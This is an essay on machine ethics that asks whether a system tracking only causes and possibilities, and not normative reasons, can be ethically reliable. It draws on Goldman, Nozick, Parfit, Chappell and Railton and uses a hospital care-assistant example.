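# Can a machine be ethically reliable if it tracks only causes and possibilities, and not normative reasons?

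## What reliability, reasons and ethical reliability mean

An agent is ethically reliable if it dependably chooses permissible acts in the situations it is likely to meet, including new ones. Philosophers disagree about what a machine would need to be reliable in this way. Some think it is enough that the right causes produce the machine's choices and that those choices would still be permissible if circumstances differed somewhat. Others think the machine would also have to respond to normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing something, and that a system which tracks only causes and possibilities cannot do this. The dispute draws on older debates about when a true belief counts as knowledge and about what reasons are. The British philosopher Derek Parfit was a central figure in the debate about reasons.

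Suppose a hospital uses a system called the care assistant to decide whether a patient's refusal of a medicine stands or the staff give it anyway. The system assesses the patient's capacity to decide (whether she understands the choice and its consequences), the medical risk of going without the drug, and the distress that treatment against her will would cause. A woman with pneumonia refuses an antibiotic. She is lucid and knows she may die, and the care assistant lets her refusal stand. The next night, a delirious man pushes the same drug away, and the care assistant has the staff give it to him. Even if both decisions are right, it is still an open question how the system got them right, and whether that matters as long as it keeps doing so.

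### Causal reliability

The process behind an agent's beliefs is causally reliable if it tends to produce a high share of correct ones. The idea comes from reliabilism, a family of theories about what makes a belief justified. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that the ways of forming beliefs that people distrust, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, while those they trust, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, mostly lead to truth. He proposed that this difference makes a belief unjustified or justified. On his account, the believer need not know that the process is reliable or be able to argue for the belief. Goldman did not specify how high the share of true beliefs must be. It need not reach 100 per cent, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) it must be well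 above half.

Goldman also deliberately left the word "tendency" open. It could mean the share of true beliefs that a process actually produces over the long run, or the share it would produce in realistic situations that never come up. He thought people ordinarily assume that the two shares are about the same and so don't choose between them. That assumption is less safe for a machine tested on last year's patients, because its results on them may not match how it would do in other realistic cases.

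Good reasoning from false premises can still end in a false conclusion, so Goldman introduced conditional reliability, which a process has if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. If a nurse enters the wrong capacity score and the care assistant then overrules a lucid patient, the decision is wrong, but the fault may lie entirely in the entry. An unsolved difficulty is that reliability belongs to types of process, and every decision falls under many types. "Deciding from hospital records" might be right 97 times in 100, and "deciding from the records of patients who speak through an interpreter" only 70 times in 100. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and Goldman admitted that he had no precise rule for choosing the type.

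The definition needs only a small change to cover acts. An agent is causally reliable in what it does if the process behind its actions produces a high share of permissible acts.

### Sensitivity and modal safety

A process can have an excellent record and still get a particular case right by luck. Modal reliability is meant to exclude such luck. An agent is modally reliable when it is correct in the relevant possible situations as well as in the actual one. Modal reliability has two main forms.

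Sensitivity is the form that most people connect with Robert Nozick's book of 1981, although Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, point to earlier versions by Fred Dretske and by Goldman himself. A belief is sensitive if the agent would not hold it, by the same method, were it false. To apply the test, go to the situation most like the actual one in which the belief is false, and see whether the agent still believes it. I would not believe there was a tree in my garden if nobody had planted one, so that belief passes. The test has an awkward consequence, though. A person can know that she has hands and yet fail to know that she is not a handless brain in a vat, because a brain in a vat would go on believing that it wasn't one. Nozick accepted this. (Sensitivity also has no grip on truths that could not have been false.)

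Modal safety, which is unrelated to "AI safety", avoids the awkward consequence. A belief is modally safe if, in nearly all similar situations where the agent uses the same method, the result is correct. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard each defend a version, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains how they differ. Sosa and Williamson allow no error in any close situation. Pritchard allows none in the closest situations and a few in those slightly further off, so the definition above is nearer to his. Williamson also denies that safety is just low risk, since someone hit by a bullet was not safe from it, however small the chance had been.

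Sosa's formula is that if the agent were to believe something, it would be true. This is not equivalent to Nozick's condition, though it can look like that condition turned around. An example from David Lewis shows why. Suppose Boris stayed away from a party only to avoid Olga, who would have gone whatever he did. Then it is true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away.

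A case of Goldman's illustrates the differences. Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to show the correct reading, 38°C. In the most similar situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. Her belief is therefore sensitive. But it is not modally safe, because in other similar situations nothing distracts her and the thermometer misleads her. Her method is not causally reliable either.

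Suppose instead that Mary's thermometer is stuck at 38°C, and she uses it only on a water bath that an excellent heater holds at 38°C. Her beliefs are causally reliable and modally safe, because nearly all of them are true and would be true in nearly all similar situations. They are not sensitive, because she would still believe the bath was at 38°C if it cooled. In another case, she takes her own temperature with a good thermometer that has been accurate for years but whose battery is about to fail. It works today, and would have shown a different reading if her temperature had been different, so her belief is sensitive and comes from a causally reliable method. The belief is not modally safe, because the battery could easily have died a minute earlier and left an old reading on the screen.

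The same distinctions apply to acts. When the care assistant lets the lucid woman's refusal stand, its decision is sensitive if it would not have made that decision, by the same method, had the decision been wrong. For example, it would have overruled her if she had been confused about what the drug was for. The moral principles stay fixed in this test, and only the facts about the patient change. The decision is modally safe if the care assistant's decision would be permissible, whichever way it went, in nearly all similar situations, such as ones where the chart is slightly different or the nurse words her notes differently. A system that never overrules anybody, on a ward where every patient happens to be lucid, is like the stuck thermometer. It is causally reliable there, and its decisions are modally safe so long as no confused patient could easily have turned up, but they are not sensitive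 to anyone's capacity.

### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

Laurence BonJour doubted that reliability was enough even to justify a belief. He imagined a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he, or anyone, has such a power. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but he has nothing he could point to in support of this belief. BonJour held that the belief is not justified, and reliabilists have offered several replies. Whether a machine could similarly be reliable in how it acts but have nothing it could point to in support of its acts, and whether that would be a defect, depends on what a reason is.

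A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of believing, wanting or doing something. The fact that the woman understands her choice is a normative reason to let her refusal stand, and the fact that she may die is a normative reason against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes two roles for such facts. Their combined weight determines what someone ought to do, and they are also what it is appropriate to consider when deciding. A motivating reason is the consideration on which an agent acted, whether or not it was a good one. A merely explanatory reason is a fact that explains an act without favouring it or having motivated the agent.

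Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, separates the kinds of reason with an example. He imagines that he wrongly believes his hotel is on fire and jumps into the canal. His false belief gives him a motivating reason to jump, but he has no normative reason to, because there is no fire. If the canal is frozen, he has a normative reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate him if he hasn't noticed the ice. One could add that he had slept badly and so misread a smell from the kitchen. The poor sleep would help explain the jump, but it neither favoured jumping nor figured in his thinking.

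A merely explanatory reason for what the care assistant did is easy to find. For example, an engineer may have lowered a threshold, and without that change the system would have overruled the woman. It is much harder to tell whether anything in the system is a motivating reason. Philosophers disagree about what motivating reasons are even in people. Many once thought they were states of mind, but most now think they are the facts, or supposed facts, that the agent considers.

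Parfit thought that nobody could explain the concept of a reason in other terms. He wrote that saying a fact "counts in favour of" an act is only another way of calling the fact a reason. He also rejected what he called reductive naturalism. Naturalism is the view that facts about reasons are natural facts, such as facts about causes, evidence or psychology. Parfit held the opposing view, non-naturalism, which says that truths about reasons are not the kind the sciences study and cannot be reduced to truths of that kind.

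A fact that is a reason is different from the further fact that it is a reason. McNaughton and Rawling illustrate this with cold weather in *Parfit’s ‘Triple Theory’ and its Troubles*. It is an ordinary fact that it is cold, but it is a normative fact, if it is a fact at all, that the cold is a reason to wear a coat. In the hospital case, it is an ordinary fact that the woman understands her choice, and a well-made instrument might detect it. Her understanding is also a right-making feature, meaning an ordinary feature that makes an act right. The normative fact is that her understanding *is a reason* to respect her refusal. Much of the disagreement is about whether a machine that detects the ordinary fact and acts accordingly needs to track the normative fact at all.

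### What "without normative reasons" can mean

Someone who describes the care assistant as working "without normative reasons" could have any of four things in mind.

There may be no normative reasons at all. Some philosophers deny that there are normative facts, as McNaughton and Rawling mention. If they are right, the care assistant is no worse off than its doctors. Parfit rejects this view. Even without normative reasons, the view that tracking the right features is enough might still be correct, but its defenders would then have to explain what makes an act permissible.

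On another reading, normative reasons exist but do not apply to the machine. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from his existing motivations could lead him to do it. A machine with no motivations would then have no reasons of its own, even if the doctors around it had many. Parfit (1997) discussed Williams's arguments in *Reasons and motivation* and concluded instead that all reasons are external, so that none depends on the agent's motivation in the way Williams proposed. This reading matters most for proposals to build machines that weigh reasons, since the designers would have to decide whose reasons the machine weighs.

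The dispute centres on the reading that normative reasons exist but the agent does not respond to them. Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. Philosophers who follow Parfit think a system that tracks only causes and possibilities lacks this capacity. Defenders of feature-tracking can agree but deny that this makes the system less ethically reliable. Naturalists about the capacity reject the description of such a system as unresponsive, because they think it responds to reasons if it tracks the right features in the right way. For those who care about moral worth, a machine that lacked the capacity would earn no credit for its right acts.

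Finally, the agent may respond to reasons without having the concept of a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons for action notes that some philosophers suggest animals and young children are like this. A small child who brings her crying brother a blanket may be acting for a reason well before she can think of anything as a reason. Naturalists can welcome this possibility. Parfit's followers have to decide whether recognising a reason requires more than the child has, and theorists of moral worth disagree about a similar question. Engineers could design a machine to represent reasons explicitly, as reasons, or merely to behave differently when the reasons differ.

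### Ethical reliability, moral worth and responsibility

Ethical reliability is a matter of conduct. It comes in degrees and depends on where the agent works, so the care assistant could be ethically reliable on a surgical ward but not in a psychiatric unit. It also depends on whether "permissible" is judged by all the facts or only by the information available at the time. In another of Parfit's examples, a dangerous treatment would save your life, but you don't know that it would. You have most reason to take the treatment, but doing so would be irrational. An assessor who judged the care assistant by all the facts, including ones that no test had yet revealed, would find more errors than one who judged it by the information available on the night.

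Moral worth is the credit an agent deserves for doing the right thing because of what makes it right. In an example from Julia Markovits, someone runs into a burning house to save a child because he expects praise and a reward. He does the right thing, but he deserves no moral credit for it. He might do the right thing from the same motive all his life.

Responsibility concerns who may fairly have to answer for an act, and who may fairly be blamed for it. Someone can act wrongly without being to blame. In a case of Judith Thomson's, you come home and flip a light switch, and through a coincidence nobody could have foreseen, this badly burns your neighbour. Thomson thought you ought not to have flipped it. Even so, it would be unfair to blame you. Machines add a complication because other people make and use them. If the care assistant wrongly overrules a patient, the hospital or the manufacturer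 may have to answer for that, whether or not the system itself could be to blame.

### Five positions

- Philosophers who draw on Parfit hold that truths about reasons are irreducibly normative, and that a system which tracks only causes and possibilities, however dependably, lacks the capacity to respond to reasons that ethical judgement requires.
- Defenders of feature-tracking hold that a machine is ethically reliable if it dependably detects right-making features and acts on them, whether or not it recognises them as reasons.
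- Naturalists about reasons-responsiveness hold that responding to reasons is itself a causal and modal capacity, which a machine could have.
- Philosophers concerned with moral worth hold that an agent whose acts are right, but who does not do them for the reasons that make them right, is not acting ethically.
- Advocates of reason-weighing machines hold that designers should build systems that represent the reasons for and against an act and decide by weighing them.

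## Parfit's case that reliability is not responsiveness to reasons

The argument that a system tracking only causes and possibilities cannot respond to reasons starts from work that Parfit aimed at other philosophers, not at machines. He thought many of them had confused what moves people to act with what counts in favour of acting. The argument depends on this distinction. It also requires an explanation of how anyone, human or not, can respond to a truth that has no effects.

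### Where reasons come from

Parfit states his view most fully in *On What Matters* (2011). *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* (Kiesewetter 2012) discusses one of the book's examples, which works like the imagined hotel fire. You run from a poisonous snake because you believe that only running will save you, when in fact only standing still will. Your false belief gives you what Parfit calls an apparent reason to run, and he thinks that an apparent reason of this kind has no normative force.

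Parfit calls his view about practical reasons Objectivism. On this view, your reasons to want something come from what the thing is like, not from the fact that you want it or would want it after careful thought. Bernard Williams imagined a man who needs medicine to protect his health but would not care about his future however long he deliberated. Williams concluded that this man has no reason to take the medicine. In *Normativity* (2006), Parfit described how someone could reply that the man has reasons to care about his future, and that his failure to care does not undermine them because they are reasons for caring. Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, thinks that both the arguments for Objectivism and the criticisms of its rivals are mistaken.

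Even if the woman with pneumonia has strong reasons to take the antibiotic regardless of what she wants, Parfit did not think it followed that the hospital staff should give it to her. In *Responses* (2017), he repeated a principle from the earlier book, that everyone has rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. He thought many acts are wrong because the person affected does not in fact agree to them, even if she could rationally have agreed. So a care assistant designed by someone with Parfit's views would have to consider her refusal separately from her interests.

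Parfit refused to define "reason" because he thought explanations of normative matters eventually come to an end. Many diseases are bad because they cause suffering, but Parfit thought nobody can say what makes suffering bad. Nor can anyone explain time in non-temporal terms, or logic in non-logical ones, yet few people conclude that time doesn't exist. Christine Korsgaard complained that philosophers who hold this view have little positive to say and spend their energy attacking other views. Parfit agreed that he would mostly be attacking other views, and said his beliefs about normativity left him no alternative.

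### Truths that cause nothing

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare once had a young Swiss guest who read Camus and decided that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is only to express concern about it. The young man was plainly concerned about several things, so he gave up his conclusion. Hare also proposed a thought experiment about two worlds. In one, values are part of the fabric of things. In the other, those values no longer exist, but people go on caring about the same things as before. Hare claimed that there was no difference between the two worlds.

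Parfit replied with an analogy to arithmetic. Someone who thinks that 5 + 3 = 8 is true because people who add the numbers nearly always get 8 might ask what would be different in a world where arithmetical truths were not necessary, if everybody there did the same sums and got the same answers. Nothing would be different, but only because there could not be such a world. Similarly, intense suffering is either bad in every possible world or, if Hare is right that badness is not something suffering could have, bad in none.

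This limits what modal tests can check. Someone checking the care assistant can ask what it would do if the patient were confused or in less danger. They cannot ask what it would do if a patient's understanding no longer counted in favour of respecting her refusal, because on Parfit's view there is no such situation. Suppose one system grasps that her understanding is a reason, while another only detects her understanding, along with everything else that bears on the case, and acts accordingly. They might make the same decision in every possible case. Parfit's followers can take this to show that responding to reasons is more than being modally reliable. But it is hard to see what practical use grasping the reason would then be, which gives their opponents an objection.

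Parfit also held that normative truths have no causal power. In *Responses* he compared them to logical and mathematical truths, which can be true without describing any further objects in the world. Mathematicians need not worry that arithmetic would be false if there were no numbers. So an instrument that detected every causally active feature of the ward would miss only truths about what those features count in favour of, not some extra object or force.

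By then Parfit had become less harsh towards naturalists. In *On What Matters* he had written that naturalism was close to nihilism. Six years later he was glad to find that this did not apply to David Copp's naturalism. Copp holds that if acts are wrong just when they undermine general welfare, an act's wrongness adds nothing to the world beyond its undermining welfare. But he allows that "this act is wrong" states a different truth from "this act undermines general welfare", and that the first truth is not a natural one. Parfit thought this partly overlapped with his own view. On either view, a machine that tracks an act's features might still miss a truth about those features.

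The passage of *On What Matters* that bears most directly on how anyone can respond to a truth with no causal power is in the second volume, where Parfit discusses intrinsic credibility, the quality some beliefs have of being worth holding on their own account. Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, reports that Parfit accepts that this quality has no causal power. Chappell then suggests that responding to it must presumably amount to having a psychology that disposes us to believe the right things. For example, the woman's clear answers affect the ears and brain of a nurse at her bedside in the ordinary way, and the nurse concludes that she should respect the refusal. The truth that understanding counts in favour of respect had no causal effect. The nurse responds to it because she is the sort of person who draws that conclusion from those answers.

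Marrone (2019), in *Sul cognitivismo non metafisico di Parfit*, finds all this mysterious. He says that when you react to a property, the property causes your reaction. To explain what he takes Parfit to mean, he uses an example of his own, a phone calculator. You type in the dimensions of a figure and its area appears. The phone's circuits produce the digits on the screen, and the mathematical relation between the dimensions and the area plays no part in producing them. By contrast, a person who solves an algebra problem is supposed to recognise that the answer is correct, and the algebraic fact does not cause her to recognise it. The example is a good one, but the phone is also dependably right about facts that have no effect on it, so someone has to say what the person has that the phone lacks.

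### Normative force and motivating force

Suppose you are in a burning building and conclude that you should jump, since nothing else will save your life. You still have to decide to jump. Parfit observed that someone irrational might get as far as "I should" and stop. A fully rational person would go from "I should" to "I shall" without further thought. But even if you stay at the window, your belief that you should jump is still true, and you have just as much reason to do it.

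In much of the essay, Parfit accuses other philosophers of confusing normative force with motivating force. The clearest example is David Falk, who held that reasons are facts that can move us when we believe them. "Reasons are forces", Falk wrote, so what can be a reason for whom is essentially an empirical question. Williams asked what difference it would make to a fanatical Nazi if there were reasons that did not depend on his motivation. Parfit thought this was the wrong question. He argued that when we believe other people have reasons, we aim at truth rather than influence, and that the Nazis acted wrongly even if the wrongness of their acts had no effect on them. Peter Railton had written that no normative force can be observed in moral practice, and Parfit similarly replied that the force we observe when we watch people act is motivating force.

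Parfit was writing about people, but the same point extends easily to machines. An engineer could list every input that affects the care assistant's decisions and measure the strength of each effect. On a view like Falk's, this would come close to being a list of the system's reasons, whereas on Parfit's view it would be a list of influences. The list might include both the patient's understanding and the colour of the form, and the measurements alone would not show which of the two counted in favour of anything.

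Parfit thought that motivation mattered. In his view, practical reasoning should lead to beliefs about what one should do, and a rational agent then decides and acts on them. He also rejected the Humean theory that a belief can move someone only with the help of a separate desire. So his ideal agent both recognises reasons and acts on them. A person could be able to recognise reasons but not to act on them, as some philosophers think might be true of psychopaths.

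### The man who does not care about future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a man who plans excellently but ignores an obvious reason. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains much as other people do, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. If a surgeon offers him an agonising operation next Tuesday or a much milder one on Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will feel the pain, and he has no strange beliefs about time or the calendar. Parfit called this attitude Future Tuesday Indifference.

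The man reasons correctly from ends to means. He might compare anaesthetists carefully for an operation on a Wednesday but not for one on a Tuesday, which makes sense given what he cares about. It is hard to criticise him using theories that derive reasons from a person's desires, even the desires he would have with full information, because he already has that information. Parfit can criticise him because, on his view, what agony is like gives the man a reason to avoid it. Agony is as bad on a Tuesday as on a Wednesday, so the day gives him no reason to discount it.

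A machine could have a similar defect. A care assistant might accurately predict how distressed each patient would be, then multiply the figure by zero for patients on one ward. It would lack no information and would carry out its decision rule perfectly.

The example shows that an agent can be very good at pursuing its aims without responding to a reason. But it does not yet show that an ethically reliable agent can do this, because the man chooses badly, and anyone who watched his choices about Tuesdays would notice.

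For a case of the second kind, suppose the man has also promised his sister that he will always plan as if he cared about Tuesdays, and that he never breaks a promise. Now he chooses the milder operation every time, and he would do so in nearly all similar situations. He does this to keep his word, and the prospect of agony on Tuesday still carries no weight with him. His choices are therefore reliable even though he is not responding to the right reason. But his indifference would show if his sister released him from the promise, so a naturalist can say that the difference between him and a normal patient is a modal one after all.

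### The argument in steps

Nobody has to accept all of Parfit's philosophy to see how the argument about machines goes. It can run as follows.

1. Whether a process is likely to produce true beliefs or permissible acts is a causal or modal matter. It depends on how the process works and on what it would produce if circumstances were different. (This is the reliabilists' starting point, and a follower of Parfit can accept it.)
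2. That a fact counts in favour of a belief or an act is an irreducibly normative truth. It is not a truth about causes, possibilities or anyone's psychology. (Parfit.)
3. So a process can be reliable without anything in it recognising what counts in favour of its results. (An inference from the first two steps, in the spirit of what Parfit says about motivating force.)
4. Ethical judgement requires an agent to recognise reasons, reach beliefs about what it should do, and act on them. (Parfit, writing about people.)
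5. A machine that registers only causal and modal matters recognises no normative truths. (A later extension.)
6. Such a machine therefore lacks what ethical judgement requires, however reliable it is. (A later extension.)

One of Parfit's own examples supports the third step. Flood water is rising around 100 miners trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. In Kiesewetter's version, flooding one shaft gives an even chance of saving all the miners or killing them all, while flooding both is certain to save 90. Judged by all the facts, you never ought to flood both, because flooding the empty shaft would have saved everyone. Suppose one machine picks a shaft at random and another always floods both. The first is right half the time by that standard and saves 50 miners on average. The second is never right but always saves 90. An engineer who kept the machine with the higher share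 of correct acts would keep the first, even though it saves fewer miners on average.

A sensible engineer would instead count an act as correct if it was right on the available evidence. To choose that standard, she needs a view about what matters when deciding under uncertainty, and she cannot get one from the machines' scores. This supports Parfit's claim that facts about reliability are not facts about reasons. But if the engineer holds that view herself, she can build the second machine, which then needs no view of its own.

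Kiesewetter thinks that the miners also cause trouble for Parfit. Parfit agrees that people who must decide without knowing all the facts need to know what they ought to do on the evidence. Yet he defines this kind of "ought" in terms of apparent reasons, and he denies that merely apparent reasons have normative force. Either the "ought" that people use to make decisions is not normative, which is hard to believe, or mere appearances are enough for normativity, which Parfit should not accept. Kiesewetter considers the reply that you may have no reason to do what the evidence favours, but that you and others do have reasons to approve or criticise what you do. He doubts that this works, because someone faced with the flooding shafts wants to know what to do. If he is right, the fourth step is less clear than it looks. It requires an agent to respond to reasons, but Parfit has not explained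 what an agent responds to when it decides well on incomplete information, as a hospital system nearly always must.

### The weakest step

The fifth step has the most serious problem, because "registers only causal and modal matters" could mean two things.

The claim that a machine tracks only causes and possibilities could describe how the machine works. Causes produce all its outputs, and normative truths are not causes. That is true of the care assistant, but on Parfit's view it is equally true of the nurse, since truths about reasons have no causal effect on her brain either. If working by causes were enough to stop an agent from responding to reasons, nobody would ever respond to one. The calculator also shows that the lack of causal power cannot be the obstacle on its own, since necessary truths have no causal power and calculators still get them right.

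The phrase could instead describe what the machine represents. On this reading, the machine has states that stand for pulse, age and capacity score, and perhaps for what would happen if the patient went untreated, but none that stands for one thing counting in favour of another. The step is then true almost by definition, but philosophy cannot settle in advance whether a particular machine is like that. We can also ask why lacking such states should matter. An agent may respond to a reason-giving fact without thinking of it as a reason, as the small child with the blanket seems to, so a machine without the concept of a reason might still be able to respond to reasons.

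Chappell's own proposal about moral knowledge fits this possibility well. He suggests that some psychologies are "fitting", meaning that they match the normative facts. If P would be a reason to believe Q, an agent with a fitting psychology is inclined to believe Q when P appears true. If an outcome is worth wanting for itself, she wants it. She doesn't need to think "this is a reason". Having the concept of a reason also doesn't guarantee a good response. Chappell mentions people who sincerely hold that pain matters only on days other than Tuesday. They have a mistaken view about what matters, whereas a man who just fails to care might have no such view.

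A follower of Parfit can reply that Parfit talks about reasons differently from most philosophers. In *Giving reasons and given reasons*, Broome imagines that walnuts would kill you. Many philosophers would say that this fact *is* a reason for you to avoid them, whereas Parfit says that it *gives* you a reason. If the fact is the reason, a machine that responds to it in the right way is plausibly responding to a reason. But if the fact only gives the reason, Parfit's follower can say that the machine responds to the fact and misses the reason itself.

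Parfit's remarks about properties in *Responses* allow a similar reply. "Being the only even prime number" and "being the positive square root of 4" pick out the same number in every possible world, so they are the same property in a coarse sense but two properties in a finer sense. A device that always found the only even prime would always find the positive square root of 4, even if nothing in it represented square roots. Similarly, a care assistant might detect whatever always goes with wrongness, and so detect wrongness in the coarse sense, without grasping it in the finer sense.

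These replies show that the nurse, unlike such a machine, can believe that the patient's understanding is a reason. They don't show that the machine therefore cannot respond to reasons. The fourth step combines recognising a reason, believing that one should act on it, and acting. A machine without normative concepts clearly lacks the belief, but concluding that it cannot respond to reasons at all requires assuming that nobody can respond to a reason without such a belief. Parfit's remarks about intrinsic credibility don't obviously support that assumption, and on Chappell's reading of them, a suitable set of dispositions might be enough. The argument therefore gives good grounds for thinking that a reliable machine might have no ethical beliefs, but weaker grounds for thinking that it could not respond to reasons.

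### What the account implies for the care assistant

If responding to reasons is a matter of having the right dispositions, a great deal depends on how wide a range of facts those dispositions cover. A very simple care assistant might let a refusal stand whenever the capacity score is above 70. It would respond to one reason-giving fact, or at least to a score that stands in for it. Now suppose that a delirious man wrote a letter last month, when he was well, clearly refusing this drug. The letter counts in favour of leaving him untreated, perhaps decisively, and the nurse would see that it mattered. The simple system cannot take it into account. A better system might, along with many other things its designers never listed. It would come much closer to having what Chappell calls a fitting psychology, if a machine can have a psychology at all. Nothing in Parfit's account of how we respond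 to truths without causal power requires the responder to have neurons.

Where the care assistant's dispositions came from may matter too. Suppose the hospital trained it by rewarding agreement with senior nurses' ratings, whether or not the nurses were right. Parfit would have had some reason to be suspicious. He conceded that if evolution had produced most of our normative beliefs, that would count strongly against the idea that we hold them in response to their credibility, and he argued at length that it had not. Chappell finds the concession puzzling because, if evolution did not cause those beliefs, some other natural process did, and credibility was not a competing cause in either case. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), he accuses Parfit of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its origin rather than by whether there is a good justification for it.

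I think Chappell has the stronger argument, though neither side can settle this dispute about origins by experiment. The nurse also learned much of what she knows by copying older nurses, and nobody thinks this alone stops her from seeing why a refusal matters. If Chappell is right, the care assistant's training target is a reason to examine particular decisions closely, especially where the senior nurses were likely to have been wrong, but it does not show that the system responds only to their approval.

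Parfit's account is least helpful to someone who thinks that the nurse recognises a reason while the care assistant only behaves as if it does. That person needs to say what recognition is, so that others can look for it in both. Parfit admitted that people who share his view cannot say much about how we recognise normative truths. He thought this was no objection to the existence of such truths, and he may be right, but it leaves his followers unable to show that the machine lacks what the nurse has.

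## The case that reliable sensitivity to the right features is enough

Even if the nurse grasps something that the care assistant cannot, patients may be no worse off with the assistant. They need the right decision from either one, including on nights when something unusual happens. Defenders of feature-tracking think a machine can provide this by tracking the features that make actions right.

### What Railton means by sensitivity

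Parfit accused Peter Railton, among other philosophers, of confusing normative force with motivating force. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) defines sensitivity to ethical concerns, to a first approximation, as a robust, reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of situations, actions, agents or outcomes, and to respond appropriately to those features. This sensitivity is a standing capacity, unlike Nozick's, which is a condition on a single belief or decision.

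Railton does not think the capacity requires feelings. "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" is a better translation of the French poem's question "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" than "Where are the snows of previous years?", and a program might choose it without feeling nostalgic. Similarly, a machine might work out how distressed a patient is, and give that weight in its decision, without feeling distress itself. Railton also points out that companies and governments have no emotions or unified consciousness, yet they make commitments and hold themselves to norms.

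Railton is a naturalist about reasons, but in the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020) he presents much of what he says about ethical learning as compatible with other views. Kantians, pragmatists and followers of Parfit could all accept it. A follower of Parfit might agree about how people come to detect the right features and dispute only whether detecting them amounts to responding to reasons.

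### How children learn it

Railton thinks children become ethically sensitive largely by learning to predict the people around them. In the first weeks of life, infants form expectations about the sounds of speech and pay more attention when they hear something unexpected. By nine months they can work out people's goals from their behaviour, and by the end of the first year they are starting to tell intentional acts from accidents. This distinction helps them predict what someone will do next, and they will also need it to judge whether someone hurt them on purpose.

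A child who assumes that everybody wants what she wants will often predict wrongly. She gradually learns that other people have different desires, and then that they have different beliefs, some of them false. She also learns to represent the social world from a point of view other than her own. Foraging animals map their surroundings both relative to themselves and independently of their own position, and Railton thinks infants do something similar with people. Infants watch how an adult treats others and use this to decide whom to learn from.

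None of this could start without some trust. An infant cannot check her eyes without using them, so she has to rely on them first and correct her mistakes later. If she trusted no adult until one had proved reliable, she would miss the experiences that could teach her whom to trust. In their second year, many infants will also try to help a stranger finish a task he has failed at, without any assurance of getting something back.

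By the age of three or four, children can use this understanding to reject an adult's orders. In the interview, Railton gives the example of a substitute teacher who says that children in her classroom raise a hand before speaking. The children comply. If she tells them instead to jab the next child with a pencil, they refuse, even if no one has taught them a rule against it, and explain that it would hurt the other child.

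These findings support Railton's claim that children learn a good deal of ethics without explicit teaching. They don't show that learning to predict people is enough to make someone ethical, since a con artist predicts people very well. Railton replies that infants start out disposed to cooperate as well as curious, and that someone who can exploit a community may be poor at building one. He also admits that as infants become more socially sophisticated, they begin to favour familiar people and, later, their own group. So a machine that learned as children do would need the right starting dispositions, and might also pick up some wrong ones.

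### Judging without principles

Railton thinks adults use the same kind of understanding and often cannot put it into words. For years he has polled his students about runaway trolleys. About 80 per cent say you should pull a lever that diverts a trolley from five workers towards one. About 75 per cent say you should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Some psychologists attribute the difference to an automatic revulsion at using muscular force on someone, so Railton invented two cases without pushing. In one, you beckon to a man across the track, who steps in front of the trolley and stops it. In the other, you wave the five workers off the track, but a bystander sees your gesture and steps into the trolley's path. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the students say you should not beckon, while 70 to 90 per cent say you should wave.

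Railton then asked the students whether they would trust a roommate less if they learned he had done each of these things. Most said they would if he had pushed or beckoned, but not if he had pulled the lever or waved. Railton concludes that the students are judging what kind of person would do such a thing, even though many can only say that they had an intuition.

He calls these polls only suggestive, because they were not controlled experiments. If he has interpreted them correctly, people can track a feature consistently without being able to name it, so it would be unfair to demand that a machine name every feature it tracks. But the students' consistency does not show that their verdicts are correct, since they might be good judges of whom to trust and still be wrong about the footbridge.

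### How a machine might learn it

The obvious alternative is to program ethical principles into the machine. Railton thinks this would fail even if philosophers agreed on the principles, because applying them takes a great deal of understanding. A rule against harm doesn't specify what counts as harm in a particular case, and a rule about keeping promises doesn't specify when changed circumstances release you from a promise. In *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, Railton (2022) says that nobody has an "ethical algorithm" to program in.

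His alternative is for engineers to give a machine something like an infant's curiosity and default trust, then have it observe people and predict what they will do in the next instant, second and minute. The further ahead it predicts, the more it needs to model people's goals and beliefs. Engineers could also have a judge try to tell its predictions and stories from those of human beings. The machine could then work alongside people as an apprentice. A self-driving car, for example, might learn how to combine forcefulness and deference in a crowded car park at holiday time. Throughout, the machine should remain uncertain enough about its goals to stop and ask for advice when it finds evidence of harm.

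Railton admits that he has no expertise in building such systems, and his sketch leaves out an important step. A machine that watched a ward where the staff ignored quiet patients would learn to predict neglect, but accurate predictions alone would not teach it that neglect is bad. Railton suggests that a machine could give other people's goals weight for their own sake when it compares possible actions. That might lead it to treat neglect as bad, but engineers would have to build or train the weighting in and decide whose goals count and how much.

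### Reliability without moral trust

Railton hopes for machines that are worthy of trust, but Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that people need AI only to be reliable. On their account, to trust someone is to expect her to do the right thing for the right reasons. They agree with Parfit's followers that today's machines cannot act for the right reasons, but deny that this matters for the tools they discuss, which advise human decision-makers and have learned from data with known right answers.

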